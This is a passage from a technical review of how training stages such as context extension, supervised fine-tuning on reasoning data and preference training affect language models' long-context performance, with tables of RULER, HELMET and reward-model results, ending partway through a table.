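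The team also tested the idea that long files are useful only if they contain long-range dependencies. They used an existing model to find the tokens that became easier to predict with more context, then tried leaving out the documents in which such tokens were rarest or most bunched together. None of these filters did better than a crude one that dropped the most compressible 20% of text and the least compressible 20%. The idea may still be right, because the 4-billion-parameter model they used may have missed many dependencies, but so far it has not led to a better way to select documents.

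Other developers could not reproduce some of these gains. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that adding Olmo 3's long-context mix lowered RULER scores by 2 to 3 points at every length, with the model, optimizer and number of steps unchanged. Most mixtures scored about the same, and training beyond about 30 billion tokens brought essentially no further improvement. Hugging Face likewise found that extra books, code repositories and long web pages did not improve SmolLM3's scores on RULER or HELMET.

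The starting data mixes may explain part of the disagreement. Mellum2's mix already included software agent logs, many of them long, and SmolLM3's contained some naturally long documents. Adding more long text to a mix that already has enough should do little. The models also differ in design, which can have a large effect. In OlmPool, designs trained on the same extension data differed by up to 26.5 points on HELMET at 32K, whereas ProLong's choices of long text differed by 3.7 points on a similar set of tasks. Context extension is necessary, but the exact choice of text seems to have a modest effect among reasonable recipes.

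The best share of long text is also not fully settled. Tu and colleagues call 25 to 30% an "empirically validated sweet spot", mainly because many developers have converged on it. But that agreement may partly reflect developers copying each other's recipes, and the direct test by Gao and colleagues favoured twice that share. Gao and colleagues were looking for the best long-context average, though, so a developer who cares more about short tasks could reasonably choose less.

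Artificial tasks can also contribute less to training than their token counts suggest. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, describes extending the context to 262,144 tokens in four steps. In the last step for the 8-billion-parameter model, documents containing such tasks made up 4.9 billion of at least 50 billion training tokens. Only the answers in those documents counted towards the loss, and they were about 0.05% of the documents' tokens, or roughly 2.4 million.

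Context extension can also weaken a model's other skills. Olmo 3's average mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 69.7 to 61.4 in the 32-billion one, even though two thirds of the text came from the mid-training mix. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one response, which was to extend the context in two stages, both with 64K-token sequences. The first stage used Olmo 3's long-context mix, and the second changed the balance of the data to recover performance in mathematics, code and reasoning.

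### The SmolLM3 diagnosis

SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in July 2025, is a rare case in which developers traced a long-context failure to a particular training stage and published the result. After pre-training, the team extended the context from 4K to 32K and then to 64K tokens, training on 50 billion tokens for each step. YaRN let the model take in 128K tokens during use. The team then trained the model on written-out reasoning, with four passes over 35 billion tokens. Next, they fine-tuned it on about 8 billion tokens, counting repeats, and then applied APO, the form of preference optimization described earlier.

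The aligned model did better at mathematics, science, programming and following instructions, but its RULER score fell. The team saw the drop after alignment but traced it to the reasoning mid-training. They also noted that the APO data stopped at 24K tokens, because nearly all their reasoning examples were shorter than that.

This diagnosis is plausible because reasoning mid-training had much more opportunity to change the weights. It used about 140 billion tokens, more than all of context extension and about 17 times as many as fine-tuning.

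The team fixed the problem without retraining. They averaged the weights of several APO checkpoints, then merged the result with a mid-training checkpoint that had done well on long contexts, giving the APO average 90% of the weight and the earlier checkpoint 10%. The merged model matched the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128K tokens, and Hugging Face released this version.

Hugging Face did not publish the RULER score at each stage, so we can't tell how large the fall was or how much of it came before fine-tuning. It also didn't explain how the team traced the fall. If the team tested a series of checkpoints and found that most of the fall came during reasoning mid-training, that would be fairly strong evidence of when the damage occurred. It still wouldn't show whether the cause was the reasoning content, the length of the examples, or the amount of training without enough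 long text.

The success of the merge adds little to the case against reasoning mid-training. Let θ<sub>E</sub> be the earlier checkpoint, and suppose that the team saved it just after context extension. Let Δ<sub>R</sub>, Δ<sub>S</sub> and Δ<sub>A</sub> be the changes that reasoning mid-training, SFT and APO then made to the weights. Leaving aside the averaging of APO checkpoints, the merged model is

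$$0.9\,(\theta_E + \Delta_R + \Delta_S + \Delta_A) + 0.1\,\theta_E = \theta_E + 0.9\,(\Delta_R + \Delta_S + \Delta_A)$$

The merge shrinks all three changes by a tenth. If APO had done all the damage, the merge would have reduced that damage, and the score could have recovered in the same way. The recovery suggests that the model had not completely lost the ability, but it doesn't show which stage was responsible.

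The interpretation also depends on which checkpoint was merged. Hugging Face describes it only as a mid-training checkpoint, so it could come from either context extension or reasoning training. If it came from the end of reasoning training, the merge left Δ<sub>R</sub> unchanged, and the recovery would be evidence against the diagnosis. The checkpoint's strong long-context score makes that origin unlikely.

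A more specific test would subtract a tenth of Δ<sub>R</sub>, Δ<sub>S</sub> and Δ<sub>A</sub>, one at a time. Each version would need only a new set of weights and a run of RULER. Measuring the stage effect itself would take more work, because the team would have to repeat fine-tuning and APO from the checkpoint before reasoning training, and preferably also from one given 140 billion tokens of ordinary text at the same lengths.

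Developers also need to rule out errors in the test. During work on *Apertus 1.5*, the software that converted checkpoints for evaluation silently dropped the settings that stretch the position encoding. The converted models did worse than the originals, which accounted for part of an apparent decline.

### The order of the stages

An NVIDIA study published in October 2026, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, gives scores before and after each stage. It describes a mid-training stage meant to prepare models for work as software agents. The data was mostly real code repositories and proposed changes to them, with smaller amounts of agent logs and ordinary pre-training text, in sequences 256K tokens long.

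The researchers started the larger of two models, Nemotron 3.5 Super, from a checkpoint they had already extended to a million tokens. It scored 79.9 on RULER at that length. After 25 billion tokens of mid-training at 256K, it scored 33.0. They then trained it on about 9 billion tokens of long-context data alone, and the score rose to 81.0.

Training on 256K-token sequences quickly weakened the model at four times that length. A developer who extends a model to a million tokens therefore can't assume that it will still work at that length after another training stage, even one that uses long sequences. The researchers regard the drop as a side effect of their evaluation setup. In normal use, they would put mid-training before the final extension.

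They tried that order on the smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which they had pre-trained at 8K. These are its RULER scores:

| Training after the 8K checkpoint | 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension to 1M | 94.1 | 85.9 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| Mid-training at 256K | 92.3 | 81.9 | 76.1 | 62.2 |
| Mid-training at 256K, then extension to 1M | 92.1 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 79.7 |

When context extension came last, mid-training did not hurt performance at the longer lengths and may have improved it. The gain of 3.1 points at 256K is less certain than the large swings in the Super model, because it comes from single runs and the last version was trained on 100 billion more tokens than the first. The researchers did not test whether the same amount of other training would have worked as well.

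The results make the SmolLM3 diagnosis more believable. Hugging Face put a long reasoning stage after context extension and did no further long-context training before release. The Nemotron experiment suggests that a short final run on long text might have repaired the damage directly. Fine-tuning carries the same risk because it also normally comes after context extension.

### What mid-training can teach

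RULER measures only some of the changes in the Nemotron models. In SWE-bench Pro, an agent fixes problems in real software projects while the log of its work builds up in the context window. If the log fills the window, the attempt fails. Without mid-training, Lightning failed this way in 91 of 2,193 attempts. With 500 billion tokens of mid-training and the same fine-tuning, it did so in 13. These failures also became less common in three other sets of programming tasks, including SWE-bench Verified, where they fell from 40 to 26 of 1,500 attempts.

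The agent apparently reached the context limit less often because it used fewer tokens and steps, which isn't evidence of better recall. The share of SWE-bench Pro tasks solved rose 3.5 points, from 32.0% to 35.5%, and window-filling failures fell by almost exactly as much. The match may be a coincidence, since the published totals don't show whether the attempts that no longer filled the window were the ones that now succeeded.

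The researchers also tested whether training data can teach a model to keep track of changes. They used LoCoDiff, a benchmark in which a model reads the full history of edits to a file and must write out the file's final state. A mistake here resembles a programming assistant working from an outdated version of a file. The researchers trained two copies of Lightning for 10 billion tokens on the same blend, except that half of one copy's data consisted of edits to files. That copy reproduced 29.8% of the files exactly, while the other reproduced 1.3%.

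The researchers excluded the test's projects from the training data, but part of that data had the same form as the test, so the result may not extend to other kinds of changing state, such as the plot of a novel. To learn the skill, the model needed documents in which the right answer depended on every change so far, but they didn't have to be huge. The typical one in this set had only about 6,000 tokens and three edits. LoCoDiff scores also didn't reliably predict how well models would do as agents after fine-tuning, so the practical value of the skill is uncertain.

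### Skills that change in different directions

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked several abilities during a single context extension, using checkpoints of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as its window grew from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Each test filled the new window with invented biographies, and the model had to find a fact such as one person's hobby. The biographies all looked alike, so the answer did not stand out the way a sentence planted in unrelated text does.

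Over 20,000 training steps, retrieval improved quickly, peaked at about 4,000 steps, then fell slightly and levelled off. Accuracy on tasks requiring reasoning over several biographies barely improved and stayed around 10%. The model did get better at calculating the difference between two people's ages, but it could already do the subtraction fairly well over long inputs, and finding the ages had been harder.

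Two other abilities got worse as training went on. In one test, the biographies were numbered and the model had to cite the one it had used. In the other, the researchers removed the needed fact from some inputs, and the model had to decline those questions and answer the rest. A developer who tracked only retrieval would have considered this extension a success, but users might have noticed more wrong citations and invented answers.

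The researchers conclude that extension mainly adapts the model to unfamiliar position angles, and that a small amount of data may be enough for this. The early peak and Mellum2's results support this conclusion. But the researchers tested base models, with two worked examples in each prompt, and Gao and colleagues found that some gains from extension appear only after fine-tuning. The flat reasoning curve may therefore understate what the later training steps achieved. Base models have also had little training in when to decline a question, so post-training could reverse that drop, and the researchers recommend it for this purpose.

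### Different context lengths before the same fine-tuning

If the stages before fine-tuning decide the outcome, models that differ only in long-context ability should respond differently to the same fine-tuning data. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with mathematical reasoning in *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*. They made several versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by multiplying the base frequency of its rotary encoding, without training on long text. They then fine-tuned each version separately on two sets of 20,000 worked solutions, one with solutions shorter than 8K tokens and the other with solutions between 8K and 16K. The last column gives the average of the two results.

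| Base frequency multiplied by | Finding a needle at 32K | MATH500 before fine-tuning | MATH500 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24.4 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 20.4 | 57.0 |
| 16 | 77.1 | 17.3 | 59.4 |
| 64 | 35.0 | 14.2 | 57.8 |

The unmodified model was the best of these at mathematics before fine-tuning and the worst afterwards. The version that had been best at finding the needle now scored highest, likely because these solutions are long. After fine-tuning, the unmodified model wrote about 12,000 tokens per answer but could use only about 9,000 effectively. In failed answers from other reasoning models, the researchers saw endless repetition and misquoted expressions from earlier in the solution.

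A gap of 4.6 points between single training runs could partly be luck, but the same ordering appeared in other tests. When the researchers multiplied the base frequency by 16, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 37.3 to 41.9% on science questions and from 25.3 to 32.3% on programming problems. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, gained only 1.3 points on MATH500, but it was already much better at finding the needle.

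The experiment supports the view that a model's state before fine-tuning affects what fine-tuning can do. It doesn't show that long documents in mid-training have this effect, because the researchers changed the position settings, not the data. It also measured reasoning, not recall from a long input. Together with SmolLM3, it gives developers a reason to extend the context before reasoning training, because that training then works better. It also gives them a reason to check afterwards that the model still handles long contexts.

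A longer context window did not always help. In another experiment, the researchers blended the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version built for a million tokens. Blends with 10% or 70% of the million-token version did well on demanding tasks at 32K tokens and on mathematics after fine-tuning. The million-token version alone did worse on both.

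## The view that supervised fine-tuning does the damage

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes after context extension, and most of its examples are short. A model could therefore learn to use long inputs and then lose part of that ability while it learns to act as an assistant. In 2024, Meta reported that Llama 3's long-context abilities regressed significantly when it was fine-tuned with Meta's existing recipe on only short examples. Meta found that making 0.1% of the data synthetic long examples gave the best balance between short and long tasks. Earlier versions of Llama 3 generated these examples, which included questions about long documents, summaries, and code repositories with an important file missing. Meta did not publish the size of the regression.

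### Whether short instruction data is enough

Gao and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned the ProLong base model, which they had already trained on sequences of up to 512K tokens, on UltraChat, a set of conversations that average 1,200 tokens and never exceed 4,100. They then replaced part of UltraChat with synthetic questions and summaries based on long documents:

| Synthetic long data, as a share of tokens | Average of six task types | Ranking documents | Finding a value by its key, at 512K |
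|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 | 38.5 | 65.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 | 38.3 | 61.5 |
| 3% | 53.5 | 37.9 | 62.0 |
| 10% | 53.9 | 36.1 | 70.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 18.8 | 45.8 |

The small differences among the first four averages could be due to chance, but making half the data synthetic clearly did harm. Using a larger model to write the synthetic examples did not change the result.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Meta's 0.1% is a share of examples, but those examples were long enough to make up about 5% of the tokens, which puts Llama 3's mixture between the 3% and 10% rows of this table. The table also has no score from before fine-tuning, so although this synthetic data gave no improvement over short conversations, the short conversations may still have done some damage.

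The instruction-tuning results of Xiong and colleagues for their long version of Llama 2 have the same gap. Their first row is a different model, the ordinary Llama 2 Chat, which had no long-context training:

| Model and fine-tuning data | QuALITY | Qasper | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 56.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Long model, short instructions only | 71.4 | 22.3 | 16.9 |
| The same, plus pre-training text | 76.2 | 23.7 | 17.8 |
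| Short instructions plus synthetic long questions, loss on answers only | 59.3 | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| The same, with loss on the long inputs too | 77.3 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The rise from 56.7 to 71.4 shows that much of the benefit of context extension survived short fine-tuning. The researchers added pre-training text to stop the model from forgetting what it learned in context extension. The further rise to 76.2 is consistent with some forgetting, but a little more training on ordinary text could also have caused the rise.

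The last two rows use the same long questions. When only the answers counted towards the loss, the QuALITY score was 12 points lower than with short instructions alone, although Qasper improved. When the model also had to predict the long inputs, all three scores rose. Xiong and colleagues say this makes learning more stable when answers are much shorter than inputs. Two teams that both "added long data" could therefore get opposite results if they counted different tokens in the loss.

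Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for their disagreement with earlier work. The first is that other models had too little long-context training, so long SFT examples made up for the shortage. This doesn't fit Llama 3, whose context extension used about twenty times as many tokens as ProLong's. The second is that Meta used far more short instruction data, and a large amount of it might reduce long-context ability unless some long examples are included. This is more plausible because ProLong was fine-tuned on only 1 billion tokens, but nobody has tested it by fine-tuning ProLong on much more short data.

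ProLong may also have been able to lose some long-context ability without scoring lower on three of the six task types, which used inputs of 32K and 64K tokens, far below the 512K it was trained on. That can't be the whole explanation, since short data also gave the best results for question answering and summarization at 512K.

### The length of the training sequences

In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services changed the sequence length and kept the SFT data the same. They converted Qwen3 transformers into hybrid models by replacing half of the attention layers with state-space layers. A state-space layer keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of the tokens themselves, which saves memory but loses detail. The team trained the hybrids on 28 billion tokens at a sequence length of 128K, then fine-tuned them on 1.6 billion tokens of instructions.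 Over 95% of the instruction examples were shorter than 32K tokens.

Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter models on 32K-token sequences lowered their long-context performance by 3 to 6%. Fine-tuning on 128K-token sequences restored it, but scores on short mathematics, coding and knowledge tasks were 2 to 2.5% lower. The team averaged the weights of the two versions to keep the strengths of both.

The 32-billion-parameter models did not need this compromise, because fine-tuning them at 128K caused no loss on short tasks. Their size could explain this, but so could the learning rate, which the team set ten times lower for them, since smaller updates could have preserved the short-task skills.

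Most of the examples were short in both versions, so the 128K sequences mainly packed more of them together, though they also had room for the few examples longer than 32K. The experiment doesn't separate these two changes, but another result from the same team suggests that packing alone isn't enough. When they trained reasoning models on 128K sequences filled with separate reasoning traces of at most about 32K each, performance beyond 32K degraded severely. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that nothing in these sequences required the model to carry information from one trace to the next. To address this, they added long documents to the training mix.

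Researchers have also studied the length of individual examples. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the ProLong base model on five instruction sets, using 1 billion tokens each time, and tested the resulting models on short tasks. The three sets of long examples gave average scores of 57.8 to 58.3. Of the two short sets, UltraChat gave 53.4 and Tulu-v2 gave 57.5. The researchers conclude that long examples improve short-task performance, but Tulu-v2 almost matched the long sets, so most of the gap comes from UltraChat.

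They also examined the attention heads, which are the attention units within each layer. They measured how often each head put most of its attention on the token that the model was copying into its answer. These scores totalled 16.94 after fine-tuning on ChatQA2, a set of questions about documents averaging 9,500 tokens, and 15.39 after fine-tuning on UltraChat. This suggests that the training examples affected retrieval, but the test surrounded the answers with at most 512 tokens of unrelated text. Replacing the UltraChat model's attention weights with those of the ChatQA2 model also raised the UltraChat model's accuracy on school mathematics from 54.7% to 67.8%. Either the length or the content of the training examples could be the cause, since UltraChat consists of open conversation and ChatQA2 of questions about supplied text.

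The same difference affected whether the models relied on the prompt or on their memory from training. Zheng and colleagues put false statements in the prompt, such as that a Chinese city was now in the United States, and then asked about the facts. On questions about sport, the UltraChat model still gave the correct answer 77% of the time and the ChatQA2 model 48% of the time. A model that relies on its memory as much as the UltraChat model did may give a wrong answer about a long report even when it can find the relevant page.

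### Reasoning data and "attention amnesia"

The largest published drops in long-context performance come from fine-tuning on chains of thought, the steps a model writes out on the way to an answer. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned HypeNet, a family of hybrid models converted from ordinary transformers. The training used worked mathematics and ran for 100 steps, or about 210 million tokens, in sequences of 16K tokens. About a quarter of HypeNet's layers keep full attention, and the others use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size.

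They then tested recall with three needle tests from RULER. The easiest hides a number in repetitive filler, and the models still passed it almost perfectly. The next hides a number in essays, and the hardest hides a long random identifier in essays. These are the scores at 256K, including those after a repair that the researchers devised:

| Model and test | Before SFT | After SFT | After the repair |
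|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-2B, number | 56.2 | 41.8 | 40.8 |
| HypeNet-2B, identifier | 23.4 | 10.6 | 30.2 |
| HypeNet-5B, number | 93.4 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| HypeNet-5B, identifier | 75.2 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| HypeNet-9B, number | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| HypeNet-9B, identifier | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |

The damage depended on context length. At 32K, fine-tuning raised HypeNet-9B's score from 64.2 to 89.0 on the number test and from 53.0 to 98.2 on the identifier test. The model could evidently still find a needle, and fine-tuning may have trained it to answer the question properly. But at 128K, its score on the number test fell from 72.4 to 17.4. Fine-tuning also improved the model's mathematics, as intended, raising its average accuracy on MATH500 from 17.6% to 39.8%.

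To test whether any fine-tuning would have this effect, the researchers fine-tuned the same base models on Tulu-3, a general set of instructions and responses. HypeNet-9B then scored 78.4 on the number test at 256K and 86.8 on the identifier test, both higher than before fine-tuning. Its score on the number test was 69 points higher than with the other instruction set. Comparing the two fine-tuned models is more informative than the fall from 67.2 to 9.4 between the base model and the first fine-tuned one, because both fine-tuned models had learned to follow instructions.

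The control rules out fine-tuning in itself as the cause, but it doesn't show that reasoning steps do the damage, because Tulu-3 is also more varied than a set of mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on the chains of thought in a third dataset, OpenThoughts-3, lowered HypeNet-9B's score on the 256K number test to 22.4. But according to the paper's table, it raised HypeNet-5B's score on the identifier test from 75.2 to 91.4, and the repair then lowered it to 79.4. The paper's text describes this as a recovery from 75.2 to 79.4, apparently because the score before fine-tuning was mistaken for the score after it.

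### The argument from gradients

Zhou and colleagues explain the damage by looking at gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. How much token *t* attends to an earlier token *s* depends on a score *e*<sub>ts</sub>, the product of their query and key. The gradient of the loss with respect to this score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{ts}} = a_{ts}\, G_t \cdot (v_s - \bar v_t)$$

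Here *a*<sub>ts</sub> is the attention weight, *v*<sub>s</sub> is the value that token *s* passes on, and *v̄*<sub>t</sub> is the average of the values that *t* receives. *G*<sub>t</sub> is the gradient with respect to the attention head's output. Training raises the score if more of *v*<sub>s</sub> would have improved the prediction.

They then treat a chain of thought as a sequence of hidden reasoning states. Each state depends only on the one before it, and each token depends only on the current state. In such a sequence, called a Markov chain, the correlation between two states shrinks by a factor ρ, which is less than 1, with every step that separates them. From this they derive a limit on *g*(τ), the average size of the gradient for tokens τ positions apart:

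$$g(\tau) \le C e^{-\tau/W}, \qquad W = -\frac{1}{\ln \rho}$$

If ρ were 0.99, for example, *W* would be about 100 tokens, and the limit at a distance of 1,000 tokens would be about 1/22,000 of its value at distance zero. Training would then adjust the query and key matrices almost entirely to suit nearby tokens. Because the same matrices also handle distant tokens, long-range recall could get worse. The value matrices keep receiving useful gradients however long the text is, so the researchers expect fine-tuning to improve them.

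The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes a Markov chain, in which information can reach a later step only if every state in between carries it, but a mathematical solution often returns to the problem statement or an earlier equation. It also assumes that the model already predicts the fine-tuning data about as well as possible, so that *G*<sub>t</sub> averages to zero given the text so far, but then there would be little reason to fine-tune the model.

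The proof also has a gap. It limits the size of the average gradient, in which positive and negative gradients cancel, but *g*(τ) is the average of the gradients' sizes, which don't cancel. If *G*<sub>t</sub> averages to zero, the average gradient is zero at every distance, so it can't show how the gradients' sizes change with distance.

The researchers say the limit applies to any training text, including pre-training text, so even if it held, it would not explain why Tulu-3 was harmless. They suggest that chains of thought require a model to use text from further back than their gradients reinforce. As evidence, they report that the tendency of words to recur fades over about 172 tokens in chains of thought and 115 in general prose. Both distances are far shorter than the 64,000 tokens or more at which HypeNet-9B failed.

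The measurements support part of the argument. In HypeNet-2B, the gradients shrank roughly exponentially with distance. The factor *a*<sub>ts</sub> might be a simpler explanation, since a token that receives little attention also receives little gradient. In Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary transformer, the gradients levelled off at longer distances. In the formula, *W* depends only on the text, so it can't account for this difference between networks.

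### Restoring the query and key weights

The repair experiment is better evidence for this view than the theory is. Zhou and colleagues replaced the query and key matrices in the fine-tuned model's full-attention layers with the ones from before fine-tuning, with no other changes and no further training. On the hardest test at 256K, HypeNet-5B's score rose from 65.4% to 76.4%, slightly above its original 75.2%. Its average on MATH500 fell only from 49.3% to 48.7%.

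They also restored other parts of HypeNet-2B, and in one version froze the queries and keys during fine-tuning. The two recall scores here are at 128K:

| Version of HypeNet-2B | Number | Identifier | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 88.0 | 30.4 | 4.7 |
| After SFT | 48.4 | 7.6 | 34.4 |
| Queries and keys restored | 83.2 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
| Only queries restored | 79.0 | 24.4 | 34.2 |
| Only keys restored | 71.6 | 13.2 | 34.2 |
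| Only values restored | 36.6 | 15.2 | 32.1 |
| Queries and keys frozen during SFT | 76.4 | 23.6 | 33.1 |

A score could drop after fine-tuning for many reasons. The model might still find the needle but answer in the wrong format, or reason for so long that it never answers. The repaired model differs from the fine-tuned one only in its query and key matrices, so when its score recovers, fine-tuning's changes to those matrices must have caused much of the drop. Both scores come from the same training run, so differences between random seeds can't explain the gap between them.

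Restoring the values was a control for whether any step back towards the old weights would help. It lowered the score on the number test, so not every such step helps. But it raised the identifier score from 7.6 to 15.2, so the effects of the two kinds of weights aren't completely separate. Freezing the queries and keys during training prevented most of the damage, which also suggests that changes to those weights are the main cause. The merge that rescued SmolLM3 reduced the changes to all of its weights, so we can't tell from it which changes mattered.

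The repair often worked only in part. It raised HypeNet-9B's score on the 256K number test from 9.4 to 19.6, which was less than a fifth of what the model had lost. In Jet-Nemotron-2B, a hybrid from another family, fine-tuning lowered the same score from 22.2 to 11.6, and the repair lowered it further to 7.6. These results don't show where the remaining damage lies.

### Models with full attention in every layer

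HypeNet relies on a few full-attention layers for long-range recall, so a small change to them can do a lot of harm. In an ordinary transformer, every layer can reach the whole input, so other layers may compensate for a damaged one. HypeNet's conversion also included only about 1 billion tokens of training at a length of 16K, after two stages at 512 tokens. The hardest tests were sixteen times as long as the longest sequences used in the conversion.

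Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned three ordinary transformers. On the number test at 64K, two of them fell only slightly, Qwen2.5-7B from 95.8 to 92.6 and Qwen2.5-3B from 94.6 to 93.8. On the identifier test, the 7B Qwen model improved slightly, while the 3B model fell from 99.6 to 90.8 and recovered only to 93.4 with the repair. Mistral-7B fell much further, from 81.0 to 4.8, and the repair raised its score only to 5.4.

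Full attention in every layer therefore doesn't always protect a model, and the damage isn't always in the weights that the repair restores. The researchers attribute the failed repair to the original Mistral model's weak long-context ability. That may be true at 64K, but at 32K Mistral scored 99.8 on the identifier test before fine-tuning, 65.8 after it and 70.0 after the repair. The researchers restored only the quarter of layers that mattered most for retrieval in these transformers, so some of the damage could be in the queries and keys of the other layers. Restoring those as well would be an easy way to test this.

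*Apertus 1.5* reports another large drop in an ordinary transformer. After general SFT on sequences of 16K tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model's RULER score at 262K tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3. A further round of SFT on long examples raised it to 44.9, and raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 12.0 to 43.9. Unlike ProLong, these models benefited from long examples in fine-tuning. However, they were tested at the limit of their context window, where they have the least margin for losing ability.

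## What RLHF and other reinforcement learning do to long-context ability

*Apertus 1.5* found that Google's Gemma 3 12B scores slightly higher on RULER after post-training than before it with 8K-token inputs (92.6 against 91.3), but much lower with 128K-token inputs (60.9 against 78.8). This drop can be attributed to RLHF only if "RLHF" means everything after the base model. Google released only the base model and the finished one, and the training between them includes supervised fine-tuning, which can cause a drop of this size by itself.

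People have claimed that RLHF harms long-context ability, that RLHF doesn't affect it, and that reinforcement learning can build it. The first two claims are mostly about preference training on short prompts, and the third is about newer methods that train on long documents.

### How short preference data could do harm

RLHF trains a model π<sub>θ</sub> to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the model it started as, π<sub>ref</sub>. It maximizes

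$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where *D* is the set of training prompts, *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, and KL measures how differently the two models would answer the same prompt. The second term is a penalty meant to protect abilities that the reward doesn't cover. Both terms are averages over the prompts in *D*, however. If the longest prompt has 4,000 tokens, the model's answers to inputs of 100,000 tokens could change completely and the penalty would not rise. DPO has the same gap, because its loss compares the model with its starting point only on the pairs in the data.

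How much long-context behaviour changes depends on how far training moves the weights, and preference training is usually a small stage. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model was trained for one pass on about 246,000 preference pairs with sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, or at most 2 billion tokens in total. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 155 billion tokens, at ten times the learning rate. Even with a further round of preference training, the whole stage was small next to supervised fine-tuning.

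Adding long prompts would close the gap in the penalty, but the answers would still need to be scored. Few people will read a 300-page report to decide which of two summaries is better, so developers would rely on a reward model. If the reward model can't use the report either, it may give a higher score to whichever summary sounds better, and the language model would learn to give the report little weight.

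### How well reward models judge long inputs

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *LongRM*. They took questions about long texts from existing datasets, collected answers from several language models, and ranked the answers with automatic measures such as overlap with a reference answer. A judge then saw the text, the question and two answers, and picked the better one, so guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the judge's score on RewardBench, a standard test with short prompts.

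| Judge | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Short test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 | 85.4 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 59.5 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 | 89.0 |
| Con-J 7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 88.1 |

All five do well on short prompts, so a developer who checked only RewardBench would miss the differences at 128K. But low scores can also come from replies with no usable verdict, rather than from bad judgement. A judge that guessed would be right about half the time, so Con-J's 0.8% must be due almost entirely to such replies. Con-J was built for inputs of up to 32K, and Tang and colleagues found that judges often ignored the required format on long inputs. A training pipeline could discard these replies, which would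 waste data but not teach the model anything false.

The rising scores of Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also odd, since a longer text shouldn't make the comparison easier. The pairs at 128K may be easier in some other respect. A version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers trained as a long-context judge also improves with length, from 60.3 at 4K to 87.0 at 128K. It is therefore safer to compare different judges at the same length than to compare one judge's scores across lengths.

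The judges in the table also differ somewhat from the reward models that RLHF traditionally uses. They write out a verdict, whereas a conventional reward model returns a number and so can't make formatting errors. The researchers trained two conventional reward models on their data and gained only about 2 points, partly, they say, because both were already accurate on these long inputs. That counts against the idea that reward models in general can't handle long prompts.

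Newer judges still make many mistakes. In *MemoryRewardBench*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a text of 8K to 128K tokens and two sets of running notes on it, and asked which set was better. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was right on 74.75% of the 2,400 pairs. In one group of reasoning tasks, it scored 91% when the worse notes came from a text with important information removed, but 48% when they contained irrelevant additions. On these latter pairs, no judge exceeded 55%. Training a model against such a judge would discourage it from leaving out important information, but not from adding irrelevant material.

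Only one of these experiments tested how the quality of a reward model affects the model trained with it. For *LongRM*, the researchers had a model write two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, used a reward model to choose between them, and fine-tuned the first model on the chosen answers. The source data had texts of 32K to 128K tokens. Training with their own long-context reward model raised scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, but training with a conventional short-context reward model wasn't effective. A poor reward model can therefore make long-context training ineffective, although this experiment used SFT on selected answers, not reinforcement learning.

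### What happened when developers used short preferences anyway

Meta used only short-context data for Llama 3's DPO stage and reported no harm to long-context performance, provided that the SFT model was already good at long tasks. Meta suspected this was because DPO took fewer optimizer steps than SFT. That fits the difference in scale described above, but Meta didn't publish scores from before and after DPO.

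Alibaba also used only short instructions in reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Turbo, a model with a million-token window. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) explains that training on long inputs was expensive and that few reward models could provide suitable rewards for long tasks. According to the report, training on short instructions still brought the model's answers on long tasks closer to human preferences, but it gives no scores for this effect.

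A month later, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, did publish some. They trained three million-token models on preference pairs of at most 8,192 tokens, using a method similar to DPO, and tested them on LongBench-Chat, where a language model grades answers to questions about long texts on a scale up to 10:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 7.32 | 8.08 |
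| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M | 8.56 | 8.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 7.60 | 8.34 |

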